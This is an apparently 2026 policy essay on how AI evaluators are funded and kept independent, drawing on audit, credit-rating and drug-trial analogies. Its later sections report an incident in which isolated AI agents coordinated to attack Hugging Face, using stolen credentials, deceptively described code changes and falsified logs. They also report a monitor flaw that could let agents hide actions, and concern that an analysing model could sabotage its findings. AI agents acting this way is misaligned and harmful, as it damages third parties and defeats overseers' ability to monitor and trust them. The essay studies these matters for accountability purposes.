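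These results are compatible because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator rarely imposed its severest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, but it did in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, so honest reports mattered most to the dirtiest plants. Part of the estimated effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings count for less, although Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine.

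The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once instead of assigning it at random. They think some of the changes would have failed alone. An auditor with a higher fee but no re-checks could keep the money and still invent readings. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little couldn't afford to do the work.

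Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant than under the old system, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. They tentatively put the total cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people doing the re-checks might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong.

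The Gujarat study is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report. AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution audits, because a second team can measure the same chimney again and get a similar number but can't easily tell whether an AI evaluator overlooked an unusual danger. There are also fewer evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas only two or three groups may be able to test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. A lottery between two groups still prevents the developer from choosing the more lenient one, but it gives neither group much reason to fear losing work to better competitors.

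Annual lotteries would also waste knowledge, because an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a lot about each client. An AI evaluator could serve one developer for a single three-year term, with no early dismissal and no renewal. It could use what it learned from one model when evaluating the next, and it still wouldn't lose future business by writing an unfavourable report.

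### Bond ratings, drug trials and Enron

Bond ratings offer a longer record of what happens when the payer changes. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level once it charged issuers.

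That rise doesn't prove that S&P's new ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before. But the ratings rose only for bonds on which S&P could expect higher fees or whose issuers were less creditworthy. A general correction would probably have affected other bonds too, so the desire to please issuers is the better explanation. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

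Drug trials show that a sponsor can affect the published evidence without changing the results of any trial. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug appeared about 36 per cent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Differences in trial design and patients explained little of the gap. Oostrom found evidence that manufacturers left unfavourable trials unpublished, and the gap narrowed as rules on registering trials in advance came into force.

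An AI developer could create the same bias by paying ten honest evaluators and allowing only those with the most reassuring findings to publish. Changing who pays would not prevent this if the developer still controlled publication. It would be better to give the evaluators editorial control and have them register their tests in advance.

A client can influence an auditor even when its fees are a small share of the auditor's revenue. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Together these fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm appeared to have more to lose by damaging its reputation than by losing Enron. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, and losing it would have hurt the partners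 there much more than the firm as a whole. In 2001, after Enron complained about an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen took him off the account.

Enron collapsed later that year, after admitting that it had overstated its profits. In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, conclude from this case that financial dependence undermines oversight. But one case can't show how often this happens. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between the consulting fees that struggling companies paid their auditors and the auditors' willingness to warn that these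 companies might fail. Fear of lawsuits and of losing other clients may have kept most auditors honest.

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act prohibited auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal auditing. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and required the partner in charge of the audit to change every five years. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change their audit firm regularly, but Congress did not require it. The company still pays its auditor and can usually keep the same firm for decades. Auditors therefore lost the income from the prohibited services but still have an incentive to keep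 the audit contract.

Similarly, the AI Evaluator Forum's limit on other business with developers would stop an evaluator from earning most of its money by helping a developer build the safeguards it is supposed to test, but the evaluator would still have a reason to avoid losing the evaluation contract.

### Who should pay for AI evaluation

Changing the payer can free an evaluator from one kind of pressure and expose it to another.

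| Who pays | Pressure it removes | Pressure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer being evaluated | Pressure from governments and donors | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Insurers | The evaluator no longer needs the developer's fees | Insurers care mainly about losses they have to cover |
| A levy on all developers | No single developer controls the fees | Developers may jointly try to weaken the fund |
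| Governments | The evaluator needs no income from the industry | Ministers may cut budgets or protect national companies |
| Philanthropists | The evaluator needs neither fees nor taxes | Donors may favour certain risks or suddenly lose interest |

When developers pay for evaluations, the cost falls on the companies that create the risk, and a developer in a hurry can get tests done without waiting for a grant or a public budget. These benefits don't require the developer to choose the evaluator. A government could assign the evaluator, set the fee and bill the developer. This would remove most of the evaluator's incentive to please the developer in the hope of repeat business, although the developer might still contest the bill or offer the evaluator other favours.

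Insurers have inspected dangerous technology since the nineteenth century. Koivula and Tlaie describe a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 businesspeople founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. TÜV, the group of inspection bodies that now tests products from cars to medical devices, began with this association. An insurer that has to pay for explosions wants accurate inspections, and a lower premium gives the factory owner a reason to allow them.

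AI catastrophes would be harder to insure because one fault could cause losses in many countries at once. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would bear only 2 per cent of a $50 billion disaster, so it would have little reason to pay to search for the worst risks. It might also keep its findings secret so as not to help rivals set their prices. Insurance is therefore likely to work best for common and moderately expensive faults, such as errors in software that a model writes for a business. Koivula and Tlaie think insurance can encourage good evaluations only if strong liability laws make developers responsible for the harm their models cause.

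For more general funding, Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about as much as large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would manage the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would rotate off a developer after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

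Such a fund would break the direct link between a favourable report and the next fee. However, Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, should provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can threaten to leave. With five equal contributors, its departure would cut the budget by a fifth, whereas a developer that hires an evaluator directly can withdraw the whole fee. A compulsory levy would remove this threat, but developers could still lobby together for a lower rate or easier standards.

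Evaluators would also have an incentive to please the fund's managers. A manager who trusted only one method might give all the work to groups that use it, and those groups would tend to miss the same faults. The fund could reduce this risk by approving a range of qualified groups, choosing one at random for each model, and having a second group repeat some of the tests.

A government can pay for work that has no commercial buyer, such as research into very rare dangers. But it may also want its country's developers to succeed, or want to use their models in its armed forces. The cuts at the Pentagon's test office show that public evaluators can lose much of their staff without losing their legal independence. Funding set for several years would protect them better than an annual budget.

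Philanthropic grants have helped to pay for AI evaluation so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too small and unpredictable to support a large industry of evaluators. Donors may also have opinions about AI risk or own shares in an AI company. For example, a donor who mostly fears that AI will escape human control might pay for few tests related to fraud, which would bias the overall findings even if the evaluators reported everything honestly. Having several donors with different concerns would reduce this bias.

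With any of these funding sources, a developer can still withdraw model access from an evaluator that criticises it. New funding would therefore do little for an evaluator's independence unless someone other than the developer also controlled, or at least guaranteed, that access.

### Paying evaluators to stay alert

Whoever funds evaluators also has to decide what they must do to be paid. *Both eyes open* (2023), by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, studies this question with a model of a regulatory market, where the government sets safety targets and AI companies have to buy supervision from private regulators, who act as evaluators. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so companies and regulators gradually copy whatever has worked best for others.

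Bova, Di Stefano and Han warn against a bounty incentive, which pays regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. AI companies may learn to behave safely when a regulator is thorough and take risks when it isn't. Thorough regulators then find no unsafe behaviour, so they aren't paid. The researchers instead recommend a vigilant incentive, under which the government pays regulators unless it discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

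In a hypothetical example, an evaluator earns a bounty of 5 for finding a risk. Being thorough costs it 1 more than being careless, and the developer takes risks only when the evaluator is careless. A careless evaluator notices these risks 30 per cent of the time, so it earns 1.5 on average. A thorough evaluator has no risks to find, so it earns nothing and loses the extra 1 it spent.

Suppose the government pays every evaluator 5 but takes the money back if it discovers that the evaluator missed a risk. The thorough evaluator keeps 4 after its extra costs. The careless one misses 70 per cent of the risks, and if the government discovers half of those misses, the careless evaluator keeps an average of 3.25. Thorough work is now more profitable, and remains so as long as the government discovers more than about 29 per cent of the misses.

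Gujarat's accuracy pay worked similarly, since auditors were paid less if re-checks contradicted them but got no bonus for finding pollution. The AI version is harder to run because a government may not discover a missed danger until it causes harm, if at all. Bova, Di Stefano and Han's result is also a prediction from a theoretical model, which no experiment like Gujarat's has tested.

Planting faults in a model can show whether an evaluator misses dangers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theory by the economist Rahman in which a principal secretly changes something and then checks whether the agent reports it. An outside body could train a few harmful behaviours into a copy of a model and give the evaluator both the copy and the original. Suppose it plants five faults and the evaluator must find at least three to pass. A thorough evaluator that finds each fault 80 per cent of the time would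 pass 94 per cent of the time, while a careless one that finds each fault 40 per cent of the time would pass 32 per cent of the time.

The developer controls the model, so it would have to allow the extra training. Evaluators might also become good at finding planted faults that don't much resemble natural ones. The test would still reveal an evaluator that had hardly searched, which can't be told from a clean report on the real model.

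## Funding and conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

Few outside organisations can test the most advanced models. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has a few dozen groups worldwide. Some rely on donations, others on investors or fees from developers. Even a group that takes no money from a developer usually needs something else from it, such as access to a model before release.

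### Where the money comes from

METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, is funded mainly by donations. It lists foundations, pooled philanthropic funds, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its policy on these donations used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in the online forum thread *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to them if the employees were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

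According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Over three years, $71 million would be about $24 million a year, less than double the 2024 figure. METR also said it took no payment from OpenAI for its report on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

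Other evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries. CNBC reports that the company announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year. Its investors will expect a return, a pressure that METR's donors don't create. Irregular, whose cybersecurity tests went wrong in 2026, contracts for several competing developers and has an interest in keeping them as clients. Anthropic directly pays Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate its models.

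Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the nonprofit research group Transluce, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it wants AI evaluation to be modelled on larger, well-established industries. This is a broad standard, since such industries include company auditing and credit rating.

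Developers also support outside research less directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropists, contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which had over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, lists the fund as one of its main supporters.

### Other ties between evaluators and developers

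Evaluators can have a stake in a developer's success without sending it an invoice.

| Tie | Example | Why it might soften or distort a report |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Anthropic pays Faculty for its evaluation | Criticism may end the contract |
| Other business | Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to companies | Criticism may drive away those customers |
| Free computing power | METR uses developers' models without paying for all the computation | A developer can start charging |
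| Equity | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI | An owner may gain from a kind or harsh report |
| Donors' investments | Early investors in Anthropic fund evaluators | Evaluators may avoid findings that hurt a donor |
| Careers | An evaluator discusses a job with the company under examination | Criticism may end the discussion |
| Future access | METR needs developers to share unreleased models | Criticism may mean no invitation next time |

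Money can replace some of these benefits. METR's $71 million in commitments could buy a great deal of computing power, but not access to unreleased models. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments since 2023, 19 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

METR has been open about how this dependence affects its work. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and its partner Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, said they had worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They said this worry shaped their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack, but they stood by its findings. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and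 OpenAI, METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This made the report less useful to customers and regulators who want to know which of the four is the least careful.

However, METR has also publicly criticised a developer's work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic still let METR assess Claude Opus 5.5 that September, under an unpaid agreement. So an evaluator doesn't automatically lose access after publishing a critical report, though a smaller, less well-known group might fare worse, and METR had criticised an argument rather than asked Anthropic to cancel a product.

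Donors' investments are harder to judge. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. All three also fund AI safety. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz and his wife fund Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists all three organisations.

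A donor who has invested in Anthropic could gain from a lenient report on Anthropic or a harsh one on OpenAI. The same donor may also fear AI enough to prefer an alarming report on both. Donors' influence is therefore likely to vary in direction, so a reader can't correct for it by assuming that every finding is too reassuring. A donor's influence matters more when an evaluator relies on that donor alone. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives amounts for about $50 million in donations to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, and about 96 per cent of that came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI also invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares. One bad test result would make little difference to a diversified portfolio, so this conflict seems minor compared with its reliance on Coefficient Giving.

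### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. According to NPR, that partnership is meant to get more companies to adopt Anthropic's tools.

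Accenture therefore has an interest in Anthropic's sales as well as in its own evaluation fee. Even if a neutral fund, rather than Anthropic, paid Faculty, a report that Claude's safeguards were weak might still put off the business customers whom the other part of Accenture is trying to win. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter includes a rule against other business that would exclude this arrangement, but Anthropic is not obliged to follow the letter.

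In a blog post quoted by CNBC, Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was important and urgent, and that there was no settled system for paying independent evaluators. It said it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, and that it was discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the business partnership. Anthropic did not answer NPR's questions about it, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, which makes independence and transparency critical. He is right, but his statement doesn't explain how Accenture would keep its sales staff away from its evaluators.

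There is a reasonable case for choosing Accenture. Anthropic wanted evaluators quickly, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Accenture, with annual revenue of about $70 billion, could survive without Anthropic's business. But Arthur Andersen as a whole didn't depend on Enron either, and its local partners still had reason to please the client. Protections against similar pressure should therefore cover the Faculty staff who write the report and the Accenture managers who decide their pay and promotion.

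### OpenAI and the mathematics test

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and later tested its own model on it. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 but did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until that December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

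Epoch AI said afterwards that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership sooner, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the problems, and it was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. OpenAI's staff had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", meaning that they kept it out of training. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not verify that it had kept it, and a verbal agreement leaves much unspecified.

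A developer wants a high score on a benchmark for mathematical ability, but usually wants a low score on a safety evaluation that tests for dangerous abilities. If it sees the questions beforehand, it can train its model on them to get either result.

Epoch AI still works for OpenAI, but it now discloses this. Its client list includes two 2026 projects for OpenAI, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a program to check answers to a newer set of unsolved problems, as well as work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It says it gives priority to projects in which it has full editorial independence, and it promises to disclose sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. If Epoch AI had made these disclosures in November 2024, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have treated o3's score with more caution in December.

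### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, wrote the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. METR's staff helped write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators that adopt the standard complete a checklist about their access, time and conflicts of interest. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the main clauses on independence, in which "system provider" means the developer of the model under evaluation.

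| Clause | What it covers | What the evaluator must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Organisational or financial control of the evaluator by the system provider | Be free of it |
| 2.4 | Potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation | Disclose them clearly |
| 2.4(3) | Equity, including a stake that a competitor holds in the evaluator | Disclose it |
| 2.4(5) | Evaluation staff who also work for the system provider or a direct competitor | Say whether there are any |

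Only one of these clauses, the one on control, is a prohibition. An evaluator can satisfy the others by disclosing that it owns shares in a developer or employs someone who also works there part-time. Readers can then give its report less weight, but they can't tell how much less, and the person with the conflict can keep working on the evaluation.

NPR reports that several organisations have adopted AEF-1. One of them, SecureBio, used it to report its shortened test of GPT-6 Astra, so readers could compare the length of the test with the standard's guideline on testing time. METR also includes the AEF-1 checklist in its reports. Adoption is voluntary, and evaluators complete the checklist themselves.

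### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Bak-Coleman thinks the AEF-1 standard makes compromised evaluators look independent. In November 2026 he published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which argued that evaluators, AI companies and charities share too many donors and staff. People involved in the Forum replied by sending him the standard, and in a second article in December he searched it for loopholes.

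One criticism of the question about employment is that it covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. The wording supports this criticism, since an evaluator who left OpenAI last month, or who starts there next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about earlier ties as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

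He gives three examples:

- METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer on the checklist was "No".
- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him in the *Frontier Risk Report*. The checklist for that report does not mention his earlier job, although OpenAI was one of the companies under assessment.

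Bak-Coleman's source for the talks about a job is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so the first example is less damning than it sounds. Readers could learn of the talks there, though not from the question that should have revealed them. The broader duty in clause 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts would also cover a job offer on any ordinary reading, but letting evaluators decide for themselves what is relevant weakens that duty. The other two examples show that the checklist can miss recent employment and consulting, but they don't show that either man's past work changed a finding.

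As Bak-Coleman also points out, the wording of clause 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. His example is Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and was named by OpenAI as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue its assessment. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A rival's stake would also create the opposite of the usual bias, since Anthropic might profit if Goodfire were too hard on OpenAI.

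Two further objections to AEF-1 are that it can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to get invited back, and that it doesn't require donors to reveal what they own. The first applies to any disclosure rule, because almost every evaluator would have to declare the same conflict. METR's remarks about the Hugging Face report are more informative than a ticked box could be. The second is a real gap, but it would be easy to narrow. METR already publishes its donors' names, and an evaluator could ask large donors whether they hold shares in the companies it assesses.

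Some of his criticism is weaker. He complains that AEF-1 runs to 19 pages, while medical journals manage with about one, and that roughly a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. This suggests that the Forum learned too little from medicine, but the rules could still be good. He also says that he used AI extensively to help make his charts of donors and staff, and asks readers to report mistakes, so any single link should be checked before it is relied on.

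### Shared careers and scarce skill

In his November article, Bak-Coleman argues that investors in AI companies fund charities, that these charities create supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. His main example is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the philanthropic group Longview and then co-founded Guidelight, a member of the Forum. He asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that set up the oil industry's inspectors.

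Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt have all funded both Anthropic and AI safety work, which supports part of Bak-Coleman's argument. He also makes a comparison with tobacco, citing a foundation funded by the cigarette company Philip Morris. However, METR takes no money from AI companies, and a grant from someone who once invested in Anthropic gives Anthropic much less control than direct funding would. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that independence also depends on what the public can be expected to trust. He borrows a test from METR's own policy, under which a conflict matters if a reasonable outsider who knew all about it would trust the assessment materially less.

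The usual defence of evaluators' ties to AI companies is that few other people can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise and will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with them. Its policy is to weigh the skills an evaluation needs against the possible bias.

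The shortage of qualified evaluators is a good reason to hire people who have worked at AI companies, but it doesn't justify letting them judge their former employers. If 20 of 30 qualified evaluators had recently worked for one of four developers, five at each, a ban on anyone with a recent tie to any developer would leave ten people. Barring evaluators only from assessing their own former employer's models would leave 25 available for every model. People with ties to a rival could also have a conflict of interest. According to Bak-Coleman, American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines let a colleague with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former Anthropic engineer could help design tests of an OpenAI model while the ten people without ties interpreted the results.

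The pool of potential evaluators may be larger than it looks. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can act as evaluators too. They may know less about how a developer trains its models, but they can answer many questions, such as whether a survey sample is large enough to support a conclusion, without having worked at an AI company.

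A shortage of skilled testers can't justify shared donors in the same way, because a donor doesn't need to know how to test a model. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, whose money came from oil and computer hardware long before today's AI companies existed. An evaluator with many such donors could manage without one that disliked its findings, but Epoch AI would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving.

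Someone would have to enforce any of these rules. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, recommends that professional associations for people who check AI systems investigate complaints and remove members who break the rules. If the Forum did this, an evaluator that hid a job offer would risk losing its membership as well as its reputation. But the Forum's members would then be judging one another, and in such a small field many of them have worked together or hope to.

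## Evaluators working inside the company

An outside evaluator embedded in the developer is meant to be as likely as an employee to find a danger, but freer to report it.

In the earlier example, an outsider detected half of all dangers and reported every one, so a clean report cut the risk that a model was dangerous from 10 to 5.3 per cent. If an embedded evaluator detects 80 per cent of dangers and reports 90 per cent of those, it warns about 72 per cent of dangerous models, and the risk after a clean report is 3.0 per cent. But if its agreement with the developer covers only 60 per cent of the possible dangers, it warns about 43 per cent of dangerous models, and the risk after a clean report is 5.9 per cent, which makes it less useful than the outsider.

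The value of embedding therefore depends on its terms, and eight of them matter most.

| Term | What helps the evaluator | What a developer can do if the term is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Freedom to choose questions and follow up surprises | Leave out the subject that worries it most |
| Systems | The same records, tools and models as the developer's own risk staff | Hand over a selection of records |
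| Conversations with staff | Private talks with anyone who is willing | Choose who talks, or listen in |
| Duration | Time to learn the systems and repeat tests | End the visit before the difficult questions |
| Choice of personnel | The evaluator picks its own team | Reject the most critical people |
| Redaction | A few categories agreed in advance, and a right to say that something is missing | Treat embarrassing facts as trade secrets |
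| Publication | No need for approval | Delay or block the report |
| Termination | Notice, a stated reason and secure funding | Stop the work after a bad finding |

One weak term in an evaluator's agreement can undermine a strong one. The right to publish does little for embedded evaluators if the developer can remove anything that isn't already public, because nearly everything they learn is not public. Protection against early dismissal also does little in a three-month agreement, since the developer can decline to renew it.

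### Six days at OpenAI

An early trial of embedding followed an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems. Roughly 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the researchers' findings and the conditions under which they worked.

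The two sides agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test had encouraged the bad behaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation, its plans for repairs, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

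According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that such inquiries go further, by tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

The researchers originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They worked from about 285 transcripts, records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. This sample could show how the attackers behaved but was a poor guide to how many agents did something else. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search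 for agents that used the main message board. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

To check whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small parts missing. This check is a good reason to return to the developer's offices, because an evaluator who receives one batch of records and leaves can't ask for the rest.

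Three people could not have read all this material. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each transcript were only a million words long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 40 working years to read 1,300 of them. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise the records. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

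The AI analysis was often unreliable. The model left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. It also reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the model did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk, METR's chief scientist, calls the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers checked samples by hand but often had to rely on the model's account.

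GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Most of the others were copies of an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but are not confident they would have noticed if it had. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks future investigators probably will. A second model from another source, running on OpenAI's computers, could have analysed a sample of the same records. The researchers could then have read for themselves the passages on which the two models disagreed.

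The researchers' access had other limits. They could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could request records but not search OpenAI's systems for them. At least 7 per cent of their transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the falsifications they found were small and easy to spot.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The researchers state on the first page that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This gives the public their word about the redactions, which is better than having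 only OpenAI's.

The Indian Express emphasises that OpenAI set the terms and effectively confined the inquiry to one week. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months of the agents' misbehaviour, but in less depth. The inquiry is good evidence that embedded researchers can establish what a group of models did, but it can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards or response were adequate, because those questions were outside its scope.

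METR and Redwood also ran a separate trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, in which one researcher from each organisation tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

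OpenAI received a 61-page report from that trial, and the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose any removals. This arrangement may work well for finding and fixing faults, but it gives outsiders little help in judging whether OpenAI is safe.

### Promises and the dispute over publication

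On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

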